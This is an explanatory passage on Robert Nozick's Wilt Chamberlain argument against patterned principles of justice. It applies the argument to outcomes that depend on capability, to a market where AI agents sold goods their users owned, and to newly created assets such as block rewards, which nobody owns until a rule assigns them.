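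Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), rejects what he calls patterned principles, which say that people's shares should match some feature such as need, merit or effort. He asks the reader to start from any distribution they consider just, then imagine that a million people each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. The distribution no longer fits the original pattern, yet everyone paid willingly with money that was theirs. Nozick concludes that nobody can maintain a pattern without continually interfering with people's choices.

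The same objection applies to a demand that results never depend on capability. Chamberlain earns more because he plays better, and a rule that made his income independent of his skill would have to stop people from paying him for it or take the money back. For Nozick, a distribution is just, however unequal, if people acquired what they have justly or received it voluntarily from someone who was entitled to it.

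The Chamberlain example is a strong argument against correcting every unequal result of voluntary exchange, and it applies to the office market where AI agents sold household goods that their users owned. It gives a designer less guidance about things that nobody owns until a rule assigns them, such as a new block reward or the first place in a block. The spectator who gives Chamberlain a quarter already owns it, but a miner's coins are created under the reward rule, so somebody had to choose that rule before there was anything to exchange.
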